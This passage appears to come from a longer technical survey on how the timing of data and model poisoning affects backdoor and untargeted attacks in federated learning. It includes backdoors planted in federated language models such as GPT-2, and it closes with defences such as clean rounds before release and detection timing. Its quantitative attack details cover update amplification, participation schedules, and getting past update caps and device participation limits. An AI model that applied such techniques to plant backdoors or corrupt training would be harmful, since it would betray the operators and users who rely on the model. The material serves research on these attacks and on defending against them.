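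In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a backdoor planted in the first 100 rounds also persisted in a language model. One malicious client took part every ten rounds, and the model learned to misjudge restaurant and business reviews containing certain rare words. The model was pretrained on other text before federated training began. *SDBA* (2024) reports backdoors that lasted longer than Neurotoxin's in an LSTM and in GPT-2, which was also pretrained. The results were even stronger in GPT-2.

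There are few measurements of backdoor lifespan in newer federated language models. *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors in federated fine-tuning "underexplored". *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, measures lifespan, but on six image datasets and one human-activity dataset, with no text.

Language models trained in one place offer an indirect comparison. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that several existing backdoors lost 50 to 70% of their effectiveness after a few rounds of clean fine-tuning. Poisoning an already trained model therefore does not guarantee that the backdoor will last. Training methods that reduce forgetting made backdoors more persistent.

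How poisoned examples are mixed into the training data can also affect how long a backdoor lasts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers mixed poisoned and clean text in different ways, then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. Every version of the backdoor worked almost perfectly just after poisoning, but some faded more than others.

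## How many rounds an attack needs

Researchers count a backdoor's lifespan from the end of the attack, which assumes that the model had learned the backdoor by then. Some attacks have planted a backdoor in one round, while others had achieved almost nothing after a hundred. The number of rounds needed depends on the share of malicious clients in each round, how far the server lets one update move the model, how strongly honest data contradict the poisoned data, and how regularly the malicious clients take part.

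### One amplified update or many ordinary ones

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that model replacement could plant a backdoor in one round, but poisoned data alone could not. In both tasks they tested, an ordinary update moved the global model only about a hundredth of the way towards the client's model, so the malicious client multiplied its update by 100. Smaller multipliers also gave high backdoor accuracy. One amplified update could plant ten backdoors at once, each with at least 90% accuracy.

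Without amplification, the server has to select malicious clients often, and even then the poisoning is slow. In the word-prediction task, an attacker using model replacement needed 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds, while an attacker using poisoned data needed 2.5%. The server picked 100 of the 83,293 clients per round, so eight malicious clients would submit about one update in 100 rounds, and 2.5% of the clients would submit about 250. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for poisoned data, 400 clients, or about 48 updates. By either figure, the poisoned-data attack needed dozens of times as many malicious updates as model replacement.

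A cap on the size of updates makes amplification much less useful. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a single round with such a cap, 1,000 clients and a little random noise. The attack worked only when at least 50 clients were malicious. Under one of the caps they tested, the attack failed for five of the ten trigger sentences because they required too large a change to the model.

### Where the figure of 40 rounds comes from

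Zhang and colleagues capped the size of updates in all their experiments, at the lowest level that did not interfere with ordinary training. With one malicious client among the ten in each attacked round, the unmodified attack needed 40 rounds to reach 100% accuracy on all three sets of trigger sentences. Fewer rounds would presumably have been enough for a success rate of 50%, or for the easiest set alone.

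The 40-round figure also applies to one model, a small word predictor. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-2 much easier to backdoor. When they raised the number of clients per round to 100, still with one malicious client, they ran the attack for 150 rounds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) reports an attack that works under a tight cap with few chances to participate, so 40 rounds is not a general minimum for capped updates.

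Wei and colleagues write that a data-poisoning attack usually takes "several rounds" to be effective. They credit this observation to Wei's thesis and don't specify how many rounds. They reason that the global model combines many rounds of training by many different clients, so a short attack may not change it much.

Yet flipped labels can have a large effect immediately. Tolpegin and colleagues measured sudden drops in recall, the largest of which came when the number of malicious clients rose by three or four from one round to the next. Each round had only five clients, so at least 60% of them were malicious after such a rise. The share of malicious clients alone doesn't explain the difference, because Wei and colleagues tested similar shares, from 60 to 90%, but they may have meant the time needed for lasting damage rather than for the first drop in recall.

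### How the effect builds up

The displacement model helps to explain why the numbers differ so much. If each round closes a share c of the remaining gap, the number of consecutive poisoned rounds needed to reach a fraction f of D, the full effect of permanent poisoning, is

p = ln(1 − f) / ln(1 − c)

With c = 0.05, the attack reaches half of its full effect in about 14 rounds and 90% in about 45. Each round adds less than the one before.

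The malicious share does not appear in this formula because it changes the size of D and not the speed of the approach. But an attack succeeds once the displacement passes a certain level, and a larger D gets it there sooner. Suppose that the malicious clients pull a weight towards a value 1.0 away from the honest one, and that the model's answer changes when the displacement reaches 0.05. With c = 0.05, the attack then needs the following number of rounds:

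| Malicious share of every round | D | Poisoned rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 14 |
| 6% | 0.06 | 35 |
| 5% or less | 0.05 or less | Never reaches it |

Below a certain share of malicious clients, no number of rounds is enough, because honest training undoes each round's progress before it can accumulate. Amplifying the malicious changes removes this obstacle. If malicious clients make up 10% of the round and multiply their changes by ten, the first round alone produces a displacement of 0.05.

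An experiment in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests that such a ceiling exists in practice. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model read sevens by certain writers as ones, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens. The server capped the size of updates, and the malicious client amplified its own within that cap. The attack worked with a cap of 5 but failed with a cap of 3, even though a malicious client took part in every round. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2, so the lower cap hardly affected the main task. The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, because the model had to learn more varied handwriting and honest clients had more examples to correct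 it with.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest a value of c below 0.05 for their word predictor. Its backdoors already had a success rate of 100% after 40 attacked rounds, but extending the attack to 100 rounds still made them last 44, 91 and 141 rounds longer for the three sets of sentences. At c = 0.05, the model predicts an increase of only about three rounds, because 40 rounds would already have produced 87% of the full displacement. The measured increases fit values of c between about 0.005 and 0.013, at which 40 rounds would have produced only about 20 to 40% of the full displacement.

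### Rise, peak and decay

In the displacement model, the first poisoned round adds the most. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* describes a different pattern in language models, where the backdoor part of the updates grows, peaks and then shrinks. The paper's clients were all honest, though some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, so nobody amplified an update or chose when to attack.

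The three phases began as a theoretical account, based on how the loss on triggered inputs changes as the model learns the backdoor. To test it, the researchers measured how much of each global update pointed towards the backdoor. Let Δ be the global update in a round and P the part of it that lies along the backdoor direction. They calculated

backdoor signal-to-noise ratio = |P|² / |Δ − P|²

where the vertical bars stand for length. If P has length 3 and the rest of the update has length 6, the ratio is 9/36, or 0.25. Nobody knows the true backdoor direction, so the researchers estimated it in each round by subtracting the average update of the unaffected clients from that of the affected ones.

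The measured ratio rose quickly, reached a clear peak and then declined over a long period. The peak came earlier when more clients had poisoned data, and the relationship was nearly linear. The ratio measures the updates, not the backdoor's success rate in each round. It can fall even if the backdoor works perfectly, because updates should stop carrying the backdoor once the model has learned it. The results fit the explanation that a falling loss on triggered inputs caused the decline, but the ratio can't establish this. The estimated direction also becomes less reliable when more than half of the clients have poisoned data, because few clean clients remain for comparison.

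The final success rate depended heavily on the share of affected clients. In the experiments, which used ten clients and 100 rounds, with the proportion of poisoned data held at 10%, the success rate was below 1% when one client was affected and above 60% when four were. So 100 rounds were too few with a tenth of the clients affected, while Zhang and colleagues needed 40 rounds with the same share. The models, tasks and attacks all differed, but one likely reason is that the affected clients here also trained on a large amount of clean data and were not trying to plant anything.

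A gradual rise in signal could also explain why poisoned data seem to need several rounds. The success rate may stay low while the model's score for the attacker's answer is still below its score for the correct one, then climb quickly once it is higher. Someone who stopped the experiment before then, say after three rounds, might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

### Attacked rounds and elapsed rounds

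Zhang and colleagues' 40 rounds are all attacked rounds, meaning each includes a malicious client. In a large system, most rounds may include none. Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients are malicious and the server selects 100 at random per round. An average round then includes 100 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.1 malicious clients, so 40 malicious participations take about 400 rounds. Because selection is random, the total would fall between roughly 290 and 530 rounds in about 95% of runs.

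An attacker who needs to take part only once has a much shorter wait. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) notes that when malicious clients are rare, the number of rounds until the server picks one roughly follows a geometric distribution, like the number of throws of a die until the first six. In the example, each round has about a 9.6% chance of including a malicious client, so the attacker has an even chance of taking part within seven rounds and a 90% chance within 23.

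Forty participations spread over 400 rounds also have much less effect than 40 in a row, because honest clients repair the model in between. With c = 0.05, 40 consecutive attacked rounds produce 87% of D, where D is again the effect of having one malicious client in every round. If the malicious client takes part only in every tenth round, the displacement never exceeds about 12% of D. The first four or five participations produce most of that, and the remaining 35 add almost nothing. The 400 rounds are therefore only the time needed to take part 40 times, and the attack may still achieve far less than 40 consecutive rounds would.

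Zhang and colleagues measured a milder version of this loss. When the malicious client took part in every second round instead of every round, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11, and the Neurotoxin backdoor's fell from 70 to 51. Both schedules appear to have contained 40 poisoned updates, so the gaps between updates probably caused the difference.

Long gaps between malicious clients' participation can weaken even amplified attacks. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues compared having one malicious client in every round (equivalent to 3.3% of all clients) with having one in every tenth round (0.33%). They concluded that the backdoor became less successful once the malicious share fell below 1%. A fixed schedule was only slightly more effective than random selection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed a far smaller share in their word-prediction task, but they did not deliberately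 give honest clients examples that contradicted the backdoor. If honest clients' data contradict a backdoor, it may be easy to plant in one round but disappear before the next malicious client takes part.

Tolpegin and colleagues also tested a single malicious client among 50, which the server would select about 20 times in 200 rounds. Final source-class recall on Fashion-MNIST changed by no more than about one percentage point on average for any of the three pairs of classes. However, the client had a one-in-ten chance of taking part in the last round, so its earlier updates could have done temporary damage that this average does not capture.

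In real systems the waits could be much longer. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues suggest that a federated system for mobile phones might have ten million clients or more and select 100 to 1,000 per round. If ten of ten million phones were malicious and each round selected 1,000, the attacker would wait 1,000 rounds on average for one malicious phone to be selected, and 40,000 rounds for 40 selections. The attacker would need 1,000 phones to take part as often as in the smaller example. Some training runs are also too short for a slow attack. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* used only 50 rounds for one text-classification task and 100 for the other.

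### Limits on how often one device takes part

Some deployed systems restrict how often a device can take part, mainly for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one participant. The limit is easier to meet if each device contributes rarely. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) defines a common rule with two numbers, b and k. A device that took part in round τ can return only in round τ + b or later, and can take part at most k times in total.

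Google's paper *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes such limits for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In one case with 3,000 rounds of training, the minimum gap between a device's participations had to be shorter than 153 rounds. With a minimum gap of 150 rounds, one device could take part at most 20 times. An attacker who wanted a malicious client in each of 40 consecutive rounds would need at least 40 devices, since none could take part twice in that time.

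Other limits use time instead of rounds. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) explains that Google's earlier system let a device contribute to training once in a set period, such as 144 hours. With that six-day wait between contributions, one device would need at least 234 days to participate 40 times. Ten devices could participate four times each in 18 days if the server selected them as soon as they became eligible.

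Google's newer system collects all the devices' uploads before training starts and runs the training on a server. It can then have every device participate the same number of times, with those participations spaced as far apart as the number of uploads allows. A device therefore appears to have no control over which rounds use its contribution. But all of these limits apply to individual devices, so an attacker with many devices can still take part often.

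### Starting too late

An attack that needs time to build up can fail if training ends too soon. This may be why some later starts worked less well in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, where training on CIFAR-10 lasted 500 rounds and poisoning began as late as round 450. Thirty of the 100 clients were malicious and the server selected ten per round, so each attacked round included three malicious clients on average.

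Starting the poisoning at round 100 worked well, even though the model didn't converge until around round 200. The researchers still chose round 200 for their main experiments, because the model was more accurate on ordinary pictures when poisoning began later. On MNIST, which the model learned much faster, the best starting point was around round 10 of 100.

In the displacement model, how much a late start weakens an attack depends on c. An attack that begins at round 450 has about 50 rounds to build up. It would still reach 92% of the full effect at c = 0.05, but only 39% at c = 0.01, where an attack that began at round 200 would reach 95%. The weaker late results would therefore make sense if each round changed the model very little near convergence.

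The malicious clients, however, designed their triggers using the global model at the round when poisoning began, so changing the starting round also changed the triggers. A trigger designed at round 1 would exploit a model that had learned almost nothing. Triggers designed at round 200 had an average success rate of 88.8% on the poisoned model and 77.4% on an unpoisoned one. Most of their success therefore required no rounds of poisoning, and the effect of the starting round may be due as much to the quality of the triggers as to the time available for poisoning.

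Wei and colleagues similarly warn that an attack can fail because it stops too early or starts too late. They also found that late poisoning does more damage, but their late attack still had 60 rounds to work. How late an attack can start depends on how quickly the poison acts. An attack that needs 40 rounds to take hold will probably fail if it starts ten rounds before release. The recall gaps measured by Tolpegin and colleagues suggest that flipped labels can do their damage in the last round alone. Model replacement also needs only one round, provided the server happens to select the attacker before training ends.

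## When early damage is permanent

An attacker who only wants to lower the model's overall accuracy may do better to attack early than late. Research on critical learning periods shows that a deficit early in training permanently lowers final accuracy. If poisoning can act as such a deficit, later honest training will not repair all the damage. Most of these experiments use blurred or missing data, though, so applying their results to poisoning requires some care.

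### Blurred pictures and scrambled labels

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto tested neural networks for an effect known from biology. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye early in life may never gain normal sight in it, while the same deprivation later does much less harm. To imitate a cataract, they shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained a classifier on the blurred pictures for varying numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), then on sharp ones for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up with up to three times the error of one trained only on sharp pictures.

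They also blurred the training images for 40 epochs at different points in training. The blur did the most harm at around epoch 30, while the network was learning quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off. Because the blur always lasted the same time, this is a better-matched comparison than the label-flipping experiments, and it had the opposite result, with earlier damage doing more harm than later damage.

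Some other early deficits did no lasting harm. The network soon reached normal accuracy after early training on upside-down pictures or on pictures with permuted class labels. Replacing every picture with random noise caused lasting harm, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise gives the network no information about real pictures, whereas blur leads it to learn, wrongly, that real pictures contain no fine detail.

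The result for permuted labels is the most relevant to poisoning. A permutation might label every dog a ship and every ship a frog. The network still has to tell the classes apart, so it learns useful features, and once the labels are corrected it mainly has to adjust its last layer. This fits the recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues saw after early label flipping. Label flipping differs because relabelling dogs as cats merges two classes instead of renaming them, and a network trained only on the flipped labels would have no training signal for telling dogs from cats. But nine in ten of their clients were honest, so the model still had to learn that distinction.

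To explain the difference between deficits, Achille and colleagues measured the network's Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses to estimate how much each parameter matters. Its total over all the weights is

tr(F) = average of |∇ log p(y|x)|²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to label y for picture x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average runs over the training pictures and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A high total means that small changes to the weights would alter the predictions a lot.

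The total information rose sharply early in training and fell once accuracy began to level off. Sensitivity to blur closely followed the same pattern. In a network trained on blurred images, the information was concentrated in the top layer, and it moved back towards the middle layers only if the blur ended early enough. When the blur lasted longer, the distribution hardly changed. The damage from an early deficit may therefore last because the deficit shapes layers that the rest of the network relies on, and these layers then become hard to reorganise.

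Early blur did more damage to deeper networks. But *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2024) found critical periods in much simpler models, whose layers only multiply and add, so the effect doesn't depend on the more complicated behaviour of modern image classifiers.

### Missing data in federated training

Yan, Wang and Li looked for the same effect in federated training in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021). They divided CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 among 64 clients and selected 12 per round. For the first M rounds, each client trained on only part of its data, and after that on all of it. For example, when the images were divided evenly and clients started with 30% of their data, each client first trained on about 234 of its 781 images.

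Final accuracy was lower the longer clients trained on only part of their data. The harm was severe if clients did not regain their full data by about round 20, or by rounds 20 to 50 for a smaller network. By round 20, each client had taken part fewer than four times on average. Training on a smaller share of the data did more harm, and when clients regained their data later, the model also needed more rounds to reach its lower final accuracy. The pattern appeared whether or not clients held similar data. The paper plots the drops in accuracy but gives no figures for them.

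Yan and his co-authors define a critical period by comparing two values of M. If M₁ is smaller than M₂, then

final accuracy after M₁ deficient rounds ≥ final accuracy after M₂ deficient rounds

The loss is permanent only if no amount of extra training closes the gap between the two accuracies. This inequality is not enough to show that, because it would also hold if the accuracies were equal or if the second model were behind but could still catch up.

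Their main learning-rate schedule makes that condition hard to test. The rate started at 0.01 and fell by 3% after every round. The sum of the rates in all future rounds roughly limits how far honest training can still move the model, and under this schedule that sum is finite even if training never stops. After 20 rounds, 54% of the sum remains, falling to 22% after 50 and only 5% after 100. A model that regains its data at round 100 might therefore never catch up simply because its remaining steps are too small.

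The learning-rate schedule probably isn't the whole explanation, since more than half of the sum remained at round 20. Yan and colleagues also found the effect with constant rates of 0.001 and 0.003, and Achille and colleagues found it with a constant rate in their own experiments. But Yan and colleagues' two constant rates were well below the 0.01 at which the main runs began, so larger steps might have repaired the damage.

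The same paper also tested the reverse order, with clients using all their data during the critical period and only 25% afterwards. The final model was about as accurate as one trained on all the data throughout. Reducing the number of clients to 60% after the critical period also did little harm. Missing data therefore mattered most in the early rounds and hardly at all in the late ones. But honest clients with less data only contribute less to the model, whereas poisoned updates in the same late rounds would push it towards wrong answers.

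### Larger steps can repair much of the damage

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) argues that the damage is less permanent than it looks. Pawlak repeated the blur experiment on CIFAR-10 without federated training and found the same loss of accuracy. When he reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 at the end of the blur, most of that loss disappeared. Higher restart rates gave better recovery, while restarting at a rate below the one the schedule had reached widened the accuracy gap.

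Pawlak also trained networks on 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures before giving them the rest, which left them even less accurate than early blur did. Resetting the learning rate fully restored the lost accuracy. Yan, Wang and Li imposed a very similar deficit on their clients, so a reset might also restore much of the accuracy lost in federated training. The two settings differ enough that this needs its own test. In federated training, for example, larger local steps can also make clients' models drift further apart.

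Some deficits cause little harm. At moderate strength, changes in brightness and colour saturation caused no measurable loss, fog and snow effects caused losses of less than two percentage points, and pixelation and some kinds of noise caused larger losses. A damaging deficit does not always produce a critical period. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2023) reports that, in networks that combine two sources of information, an additional training task of reconstructing one source from the other could prevent critical periods.

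In these results, whether early damage is permanent depends on the training procedure. Most federated projects don't raise the learning rate again midway through training, so in practice the damage may still last. But someone who suspected early poisoning could try raising the rate for a while before giving up on the model.

### Poisoning concentrated in the early rounds

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*, applied the idea to untargeted attacks. An ordinary attack of this kind uses the same number of malicious clients, m, in every round. Their version uses 2m during the critical period and m/2 afterwards. If the critical period takes up a share f of all rounds, the average number of malicious clients per round is

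2m × f + (m/2) × (1 − f) = m × (0.5 + 1.5f)

The concentrated attack averages fewer than m malicious updates per round whenever the critical period takes up less than a third of training. If m is 4 and the critical period covers the first 40 of 200 rounds, the concentrated attack sends 640 malicious updates, compared with 800 for the constant attack.

The concentrated version reduced accuracy by up to 6.85 times as much as the same attack with a constant number of malicious clients, across many combinations of attack, model and aggregation rule. The advantage was smaller between the most damaging concentrated attack and the most damaging constant one. The table shows the reduction in accuracy under Multi-krum, which keeps only updates close to one another, when the attacker could not see honest clients' updates.

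| Dataset and model | Best constant attack | Best concentrated attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 12.03 | 26.47 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 9.94 | 18.07 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 18.49 | 25.62 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 1.59 | 2.32 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 5.97 | 15.37 | 2.6 |
| Shakespeare text, LSTM | 9.65 | 11.94 | 1.2 |

Across all five aggregation rules and all six tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 2.6. Yan and colleagues also designed a new attack, GraSP, which did between 1.2 and 2.5 times as much damage with the early concentration as without it. The advantage therefore isn't limited to one way of constructing malicious updates.

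The displacement model predicts the opposite. If c is constant and the effect is proportional to the number of malicious clients, the concentrated attack in the 200-round example above should end with only 50 to 80% of the constant attack's displacement. Honest clients would have repaired some or all of the early damage, and the later attack is only half as strong as the constant one. The measured results are therefore evidence against explaining untargeted poisoning by recency alone.

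These results don't show that early poisoning lasts after the attacker leaves, because the attacker stays. In the example, half of the 640 malicious updates arrive after the critical period and continue to the last round. These late updates could prevent the model from recovering, or do new damage to a model weakened by the early surge.

The surge in the middle of training might also help the attacker for reasons unrelated to a critical period. Robust aggregation rules tolerate a limited number of malicious clients, so doubling their number can more than double the harm. Yan and colleagues cite earlier results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 under Multi-krum, in which raising the malicious share from 10 to 25% made four attacks between 2.7 and 4.2 times as damaging. To isolate the effect of the training stage, a researcher would have to move the surge to later rounds while keeping its length and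 size the same.

A falling learning rate would also favour an early surge. Under the schedule from the 2021 experiments, the first 40 of 200 rounds account for about 70% of the learning rate summed over the run. Attackers who get past a robust rule by keeping their updates close to honest ones have to shrink them as the honest updates shrink. They can therefore move the model much further early on, and honest clients have only small steps left to repair the damage.

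Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DeFL*, had already stated that severe poisoning early in training permanently impairs final accuracy, and built a defence on that premise. They cite Achille and colleagues and the 2021 paper as support, but those experiments used blurred, noisy, flipped, relabelled or missing data and involved no attacker. Every experiment in *DeFL* includes malicious clients throughout training, so none isolates the effect of early poisoning. The premise may be right, but it is inferred from other kinds of deficit.

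### Other untargeted attacks

A direct test of permanent damage would limit the attack to the first rounds and then continue honest training to the end. Several experiments from 2025 come close to this design in different ways.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) reports that training sometimes failed to recover from a severe attack even after several clean rounds. One of the 12 clients sent random noise instead of a real update, which completely disrupted FedAvg. But six clients trained in each round, so random selection would have included the attacker about half the time, and long clean stretches would have been rare. The data were also synthetic, with ten numeric features per example.

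Severe noise could cause permanent damage without any critical period. The network used neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. A large enough change to the weights can make such a neuron output zero for every example, and ordinary training then has no gradient with which to revive it. This could happen at round 10 or round 1,000. It might also help explain why some networks that Mapakshi and colleagues attacked midway through training were still close to random guessing after three or four clean rounds, although that recovery period is too short to show that the damage was permanent.

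*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* also reports lower ordinary accuracy when attacks started earlier, but those attacks ran for longer, so the earlier start may not have caused the lower accuracy.

### Why the attacker's aim matters

Early poisoning could leave overall accuracy permanently lower even if honest clients erase everything the attacker taught the model. This can't happen in the displacement model, which has a single best solution by assumption. A neural network has many possible solutions, some better than others, and a small push early in training may determine which one it reaches.

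Suppose a single parameter can settle at 0, where the model is 85% accurate, or at 3, where it is 82% accurate. Honest training moves it to 0 from anywhere below 1.8 and to 3 from anywhere above. Early in training, the parameter is at 1.5. An attacker who pushes it up by 0.4 takes it to 1.9, and honest clients then move it to 3. The model permanently loses three percentage points of accuracy, unless a later step is large enough to carry the parameter back below 1.8. If the attacker makes the same push after the parameter has settled at 0, it moves to 0.4 and honest training brings it back to 0.

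Both solutions in this example fit the honest data, which label dogs as dogs, and neither has to preserve a flipped label or respond to a trigger. An untargeted attacker still benefits from the worse solution, because any loss of accuracy serves the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants dogs labelled as cats needs that specific error to be present when someone uses the model, and a backdoor has to survive until release. Honest clients can therefore defeat either of these two attacks by erasing the error or the backdoor before then.

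This makes most of the apparent conflict disappear:

| Early deficit | What happened after it ended | Conflict with recovery from early label flipping? |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (Achille and colleagues) | Lasting loss of accuracy | No, the labels were correct and the pictures lacked detail |
| Permuted labels (Achille and colleagues) | Full recovery | No, it supports recovery |
| Missing data (Yan, Wang and Li, 2021) | Lasting loss of accuracy | No, clients had too little data, all of it correct |
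| Concentrated untargeted attack (Yan and colleagues, 2024) | The attack continued at half strength | No, it measured overall accuracy under continuing attack |

Another reason for caution is that honest clients' data dilutes an attack. The main blur experiments blurred every picture, and the 2021 federated experiments removed part of every client's data, but an attacker with a tenth of the clients leaves the other nine tenths of the data intact. Tolpegin and colleagues' early attack covered the first 75 rounds, which would include any critical period as short as the one in the 2021 experiments, yet final accuracy and source-class recall both returned to normal. This is good evidence that diluted label flipping doesn't cause permanent harm in their set-up, but stronger model poisoning still might, because it can outweigh the honest majority in a round.

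Pawlak's experiments with deficits in selected classes come closest to a real conflict. He corrupted the pictures of one, two, five or all ten CIFAR-10 classes early in training, then switched to clean pictures. The network kept confusing the affected classes with others. When five classes were affected, it often mistook them for the five clean ones and vice versa, but it did not confuse the clean classes with each other. Resetting the learning rate helped less than when the deficit covered every class.

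An early attack on particular classes might therefore leave lasting errors if it damaged the features the model uses to recognise them, instead of only changing their labels. Overall accuracy could remain high enough to hide the problem. The effect would probably be weaker in federated training than in Pawlak's networks, which had no intact pictures of the affected classes during the deficit, because honest clients would normally supply such pictures throughout. It would be strongest for a class that few honest clients have in their data. Yan and colleagues left targeted attacks and backdoors during critical periods to future work.

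## What timing means for defence

Honest training usually repairs the damage from early label flipping without any action by the server's operator. It could also repair the damage from late poisoning if the operator delayed release and trained for some clean rounds first.

### Clean rounds before release

The number of clean rounds needed depends on how long the poisoning lasts. In the displacement model, reducing the displacement to a fraction r of its starting value takes

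q = ln(r) / ln(1 − c)

clean rounds. Reducing it to 1% takes about 90 rounds if c is 0.05 and about 919 if c is 0.005. Measured backdoor lifespans range from 11 rounds to more than 1,000, and most of them count only until the success rate falls below 50%, which is still far too high for release. An operator can't know in advance which backdoor to prepare for, so no fixed number of clean rounds is safe. Against flipped labels like those of Tolpegin and colleagues, a few would probably repair most of the damage.

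The extra rounds also have to be free of malicious clients. In Tolpegin and colleagues' basic set-up, ten ordinary rounds in a row would all meet that condition only about 0.4% of the time. The operator therefore needs clients known to be honest, such as company-owned phones or vetted hospitals, and their data must include the attacked class.

Ten rounds of training without malicious clients may be too few to remove a backdoor. In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) excluded all malicious clients from training on CIFAR-10 and continued for ten rounds, after which the backdoor was weaker but still present. It faded more readily when clients held different kinds of data, which fits poorly with the idea that such clients' updates cancel out and leave a backdoor undisturbed.

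Some of the poisoning that survives may lie in the flat directions that honest training barely changes. Sun and colleagues designed their defence for a global model that is already poisoned. Clients run the defence themselves, so it depends on honest clients taking part.

### Choosing which version to release

A single malicious client in the last round can greatly lower source-class recall, so releasing the final model by default is risky. The server could instead save the last few global models, test them all and release the best.

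In the basic set-up of Tolpegin and colleagues, if the models from the last five rounds are saved, the chance that at least one comes from a round with no malicious clients is about 98.6%. That chance falls to about 5% if the attacker makes malicious clients available so often that each place in a round has a 0.6 probability of going to one.

The operator would have to compare recall for each class, not just overall accuracy, and that requires labelled test data. A hundred pictures per class would easily reveal the 38-point gap that Tolpegin and colleagues found for coats, but could miss the 8.55-point gap for aeroplanes, which is not much larger than the random error in a sample that small. The test would not reveal a backdoor unless the operator knew the trigger.

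Averaging the parameters of several late models might smooth out the swings in recall, but it would not remove any displacement they all share. Tolpegin and colleagues tested neither averaging nor comparing versions. Their last-round results give some reason to compare versions but provide little evidence about averaging, so an operator should test an averaged model against the best single version before relying on it.

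### When to start judging clients

An operator who can identify malicious clients doesn't have to rely on repair. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021) found in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* that looking for malicious clients can work better if it starts after the first round.

The experiments used ten clients, some of which sent random numbers instead of real updates. The server tested each client's model on a small validation dataset and excluded clients whose error did not fall over time. Detection began at round 0, 10 or 40. Some attackers were malicious throughout, some behaved honestly at first, and others switched at random. The table shows how the round at which detection began changed the global model's accuracy at round 58, in percentage points.

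| Dataset and attack | Starting at 10 instead of 0 | Starting at 40 instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, malicious throughout | +10 | −4 |
| MNIST, honest at first | +1 | −7 |
| MNIST, random switching | +14 | −14 |
| CIFAR-10, malicious throughout | +13 | −10 |
| CIFAR-10, honest at first | +8 | +2 |
| CIFAR-10, random switching | 0 | −3 |

In the first case, accuracy was 75% with no defence. Starting detection immediately lowered it to 72%, but starting at round 10 raised it to 82%.

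Al Mallah and colleagues warn that judging clients too early misclassifies them, because an honest client whose error happened to rise in the first few rounds could look malicious. But their measurements only partly support this explanation. When detection on MNIST began at round 0, the malicious clients that the defence missed outnumbered the honest clients it wrongly flagged in almost every round. A combined score for detection quality was about the same whether detection began at round 0 or round 10, so it is unclear why waiting raised accuracy by ten points.

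### Concentrating on the critical learning period

*DeFL*, by Yan and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach and is strictest early in training. For each layer of the network, it estimates how much a client's update would reduce the loss, and it flags clients whose estimates are outliers in many layers. It treats a round as part of the critical learning period if the total of these estimates has grown by at least 5% since the previous round.

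During that period, the server excludes flagged clients completely. Afterwards it only reduces their influence, multiplying each client's usual weight by

p = (1 + times judged honest) / (2 + times judged)

The defence by Yan and colleagues flagged 97 to 100% of malicious clients and 1 to 9% of honest ones, or about 0.3 to 2.5 of the 28 honest clients in each round. It may need no waiting period because it compares clients with one another in the same round, whereas the defence that Al Mallah and colleagues tested compares each client with its own past results. However, Yan and colleagues do not give separate error rates for the early rounds. Their method also lowers its threshold until it flags at least one client, so it would exclude an honest client in every critical round even without an attack.

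The results are weak evidence that the critical period needs special treatment. When Yan and colleagues changed the threshold so that fewer rounds counted as critical, final accuracy hardly fell. They attribute this to the weights that the server uses in other rounds.

Those weights could be a weakness against late poisoning. In their set-up, a client takes part about 50 times in 200 rounds. A client that turns malicious after round 150 will have taken part honestly about 37 times and maliciously about 13 times by the end. Even if the server classifies it correctly every time, its multiplier in the last round is still 38/52, or about 73%. Their experiments did not test this case.

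An operator worried about untargeted attacks has good reason to monitor the early rounds, but monitoring for label flipping and backdoors has to continue until the model is released. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts detection in each round instead of choosing a stage in advance. The server measures how much the clients' updates differ. When the updates are similar, it uses a more sensitive setting to catch small anomalies. When they vary widely, it uses a less sensitive one, since honest clients with unusual data might then look suspicious.

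### Separating honest and malicious updates

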